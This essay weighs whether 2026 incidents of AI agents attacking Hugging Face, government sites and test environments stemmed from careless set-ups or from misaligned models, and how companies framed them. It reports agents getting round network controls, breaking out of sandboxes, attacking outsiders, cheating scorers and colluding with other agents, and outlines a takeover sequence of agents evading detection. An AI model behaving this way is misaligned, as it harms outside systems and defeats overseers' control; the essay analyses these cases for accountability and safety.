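The journalist Eoin Higgins objected to the word "rogue" in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) because it implies that an agent independently chose to do something forbidden. He argued that OpenAI apparently had not forbidden its agents to hack websites when ordinary data collection failed. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) likewise held that agents act within limits that people set. An essay on AIhub called "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation", one that seems to account for a failure without identifying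 anyone responsible. The FTC chairman had made much the same complaint.

### Were they only open doors?

These critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. They say companies skipped ordinary precautions, and the companies' own reports largely confirm this. They also say the models only did what people had asked or allowed, which is wrong for several of the worst incidents.

Higgins was writing mainly about OpenAI's agents breaking into government websites, where his case is more plausible. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research. But Higgins inferred the lack of restrictions from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing a review of agents' internet use. The post does not describe the agents' instructions. Higgins also suggested that OpenAI wanted to see whether its agents would hack, but he offered no direct evidence.

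In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had a limit, and many of them noted it. OpenAI's technical report also describes an agent that tried to reach the internet after the July restart. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection but were not secure enough to stop the agent from finding a way round them.

On the day of OpenAI's admission, Mogull (2026) wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the model had been pursuing its defined objective. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, later reported that some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group, and that several ended their runs early as a result. This complicates Mogull's account, because agents that gave up their own task to help others cheat were not doing exactly what anyone had asked.

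In the UK institute's test, nobody had left access open by mistake. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) points out that the environment worked as its designers intended, but the agents could do more than anyone meant them to do. That is a fair criticism of the institute's design, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders when most of the other models left them alone.

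Practitioners outside the big developers have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quoted one practitioner who accused the developers of "fear-mongering". But it also reported that an agent at Armadin, a security start-up, had tried to break out of the simulated computer hosting a basic capture-the-flag exercise because it reasoned that the answer might be on the underlying system. Armadin's staff had to learn to add rules and context to prevent this. Their experience supports part of each side's case, since the tendency is real and a competent team can do a lot to manage it.

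### "Misconfiguration" as an excuse for a dangerous model

The other side holds that the open connection revealed a problem that already existed. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, called the Hugging Face attack a clear case of misalignment and described aligning AI with human intentions as an unsolved scientific problem. It cited METR's finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK institute had found that every leading model it tested either cheated or tried to. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a company, but these results came from different evaluators using different set-ups, so one company's faulty sandbox cannot explain them.

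An explanation based on the set-up can also make a model look better than it is. In August, *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's models, which it described as believing they were isolated, with OpenAI's, which it described as treating the boundary as an obstacle. That was a reasonable reading of what Anthropic had published, but a month later Anthropic said it had been too confident about what its models believed.

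OpenAI accepted that its models were misaligned, but critics of its post-mortem doubted that its remedies went deep enough. The company promised to train models to stop when a task is broken, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. Each of these measures addresses something that went wrong in July. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents may look different and said it was also working on more general methods. Critics worry that better monitoring and narrower training will remove the visible symptoms and lead the company to treat the model as safe.

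Cotra went furthest. Compared with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She has in mind a sequence of events:

1. Agents keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without permission.
2. They weaken the systems meant to detect them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
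4. The company hands them more and more of its work, until they effectively control how it develops AI.
5. By then, governments and armed forces depend on the same systems.

Cotra thought in late August that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Her percentage is a personal judgement, and the later steps require people to keep missing something very large. But OpenAI was slow to notice agents that were trying to fool only an automatic scorer, and agents that tried to hide from people would be harder to catch.

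### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

Precautions probably would have prevented most of the harm in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic believes that sealed environments would have prevented all of its own incidents. Hermes reports that when Mistral, a French developer, released its Large 4 model on 6 October, the company said that the model had tried to operate outside its test environment and that it had cut the model off. Dan Wallach of RAND, a research organisation, cited this as an example of a company that noticed because it was looking.

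Mistral's experience also supports the other side, because its model still tried to get out. Good precautions reduce the harm a model does, but they don't make it less likely to attempt harm. This matters more once the model leaves the laboratory, because a developer cannot seal its customers' networks as it can its own. Experts interviewed in *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* (Chee, 2026) warned that many organisations' defences are out of date against automated, persistent attacks.

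The security critics are therefore right about which repair is most urgent, but Cotra and CNAS are right that it will not be enough for a model the company intends to sell.

### Training is the company's conduct too

A third position is that the choice between the two explanations matters less than it seems, because the company trains the model just as it configures the sandbox. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have linked their models' behaviour partly to mistakes in training. If either company blames its model, that raises the question of how the model came to behave that way.

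If both explanations lead back to the developer, they differ mainly in the remedy they suggest.

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the environment | Prevents most harm quickly, and any competent operator can do it | A model that may attack when somebody else runs it |
| Retrain the model | Protects customers and strangers as well as the laboratory | Doubt about whether the model has changed or has learned to recognise tests |
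| Slow down | Gives people time to do the other two properly | The original problems, if the company does not use the time well |

Some remedies are also harder for the company than others. It can check a network in days, but retraining may take months, and slowing down could lose it customers. An explanation that points to the easiest remedy therefore deserves some extra scrutiny. Miers would reply that securing test environments is a way of slowing down, and perhaps the most useful one.

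This position fits OpenAI best, since the company trained and ran the models itself and was supposed to contain them. It fits the UK institute's test less well, because a public body chose the set-up and a private company chose the training. It can also excuse vagueness, since saying "the company was responsible either way" does not identify who dismissed the alert on 27 June, who approved the restart or who decided what training should reward.

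### What a company gains and loses

Miers thinks that companies prefer the "rogue AI" story. It excuses sloppy work, makes the technology look almost godlike to investors and helps persuade regulators to adopt rules that protect the leading companies. The incentives are more mixed than that:

| At stake | Blaming the set-up | Blaming the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for capability | The company looks careless and gains little | The model looks powerful |
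| Sales | Customers can believe that the product is safe if they set it up properly | Customers may fear the product, or may buy more AI to defend themselves |
| Legal exposure | Claimants get evidence of negligence, unless another firm made the mistake | Claimants get evidence of a defective product, and the next incident becomes easier to foresee |
| Investors | The repair looks quick and cheap | The technology looks impressive, but the risk looks lasting |
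| Regulation | Legislators may demand security standards | The case for limiting the pace of development gets stronger, which would slow the company but could also burden smaller rivals |

American securities law also penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts. If a company told its shareholders that an incident was a one-off misconfiguration when its own staff knew the behaviour kept recurring, the shareholders could sue even if no victim did.

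The explanation that suits a company best depends on what it sells and who ran the AI. A firm whose customer made the mistake can blame the set-up with little harm to itself. If a developer ran the test itself, blaming the set-up makes it look careless, while blaming the AI makes it look as if it has built something dangerous.

### What the companies said

The first public explanations do not show a general preference for blaming "rogue AI". OpenAI's explanation came closest. In July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and left out the warnings its staff had received in May and June. Miers's theory would predict both the language and the omission.

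Anthropic called its July incidents mainly operational, and ReversingLabs quotes its statement that Claude had used "basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords". A company trying to impress investors with its model's power would be unlikely to stress how easy the targets were. Hermes reports that Google declined to call Gemini's break-ins misalignment and said the model had thought the outside systems were part of the test. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" for an outage that CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) attributed to an agent that had "autonomously decided" to rebuild a system.

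Three of the four companies first gave an explanation that protected the reputation of a product they sell. The sample is small, and each explanation was at least partly true, but the pattern suggests that companies may want to reassure customers at least as much as they want to look powerful.

Anthropic's later statements are harder to explain by a simple commercial motive. Its September admissions about its models' reasoning and its own training could hurt sales and help claimants. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for candour, or that a frightening model strengthens its case for pacing AI development. But if the sceptic infers a selfish motive whether the company blames the set-up or the model, no statement could count as evidence of honesty. The sceptic needs other evidence, such as an internal message or a pattern of omissions that all favour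 the company.

In the summary of its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote "could". This small difference might matter in a negligence case, because "should" comes close to admitting a breach of duty, while "could" admits only that an earlier response was possible. The difference may be a lawyer's edit or an accident of drafting, and nothing published shows which.

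People who think OpenAI was sincere point to Altman's statement that the company paused training after the incident. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, took the pause as evidence against the "marketing hype" theory, because a company would not invent an incident that made it stop training. The post would withdraw this argument if OpenAI turned out to have needed the break anyway. By late September, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models a second time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

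The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but they do not refute Miers's criticism, because a company can be frightened by its model and still prefer not to discuss its engineers' mistakes. Miers accused the companies of choosing a flattering description of real events, and never claimed that OpenAI had invented the attack.

The claim that the motive is to shape regulation is also mostly inference. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing The Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporate accounts endorsed it. The Astral Codex Ten post put the chance that the two companies were behind the letter at perhaps 30 per cent. Even if they were, a rule that slowed the most advanced developers would hurt OpenAI and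 Anthropic considerably, so support for it is weak evidence that they plan to capture the market.

The victim, Hugging Face, also has an interest here, since it benefits when people value open models, which anyone can download. The same post noted that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had circulated praise for the "heroic stand" of a Chinese open model. The company had used that model to analyse the attack, but the model had not stopped the agents from reaching their goal.

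### Who controls the account

A company that decides which facts come out, and when, does not need to lie about the cause of an incident. Three days after OpenAI's admission, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had not explained how any failures in its internal controls might have contributed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a transcript and asked how the agent had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

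During those weeks, even critics such as CNAS had to rely on the company's account, as reporters did. CNAS recognised this problem, citing Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argued that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that stay within their own systems. CNAS therefore recommended mandatory reporting that would cover internal models and show regulators how well companies monitor them.

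Disclosure was still slow in September. Chee reports that on 24 September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health-system database in June. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in publishing its findings. Higgins cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, some of them from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Delay lets the company decide which episodes the public hears about first, although with so many to review, it does not prove concealment.

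Employees are one of the few checks on that power, which is why a dispute at OpenAI attracted so much attention. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

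The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both versions could be partly true. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, since details of its models and defences could help a thief or an attacker. Permission to talk to an evaluator does not necessarily cover sharing everything. But even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, staff who see colleagues dismissed over contact with an evaluator may tell the next evaluator less. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three employees shared, what their permissions covered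 and whether OpenAI had punished similar conduct before.

Nothing published shows that OpenAI fired them to protect its explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The dismissals matter to that explanation because the outside investigation largely left out the company's own decisions. Outsiders would have to get most of any further information about those decisions from OpenAI's staff, or from internal records that a court or regulator forces the company to hand over.
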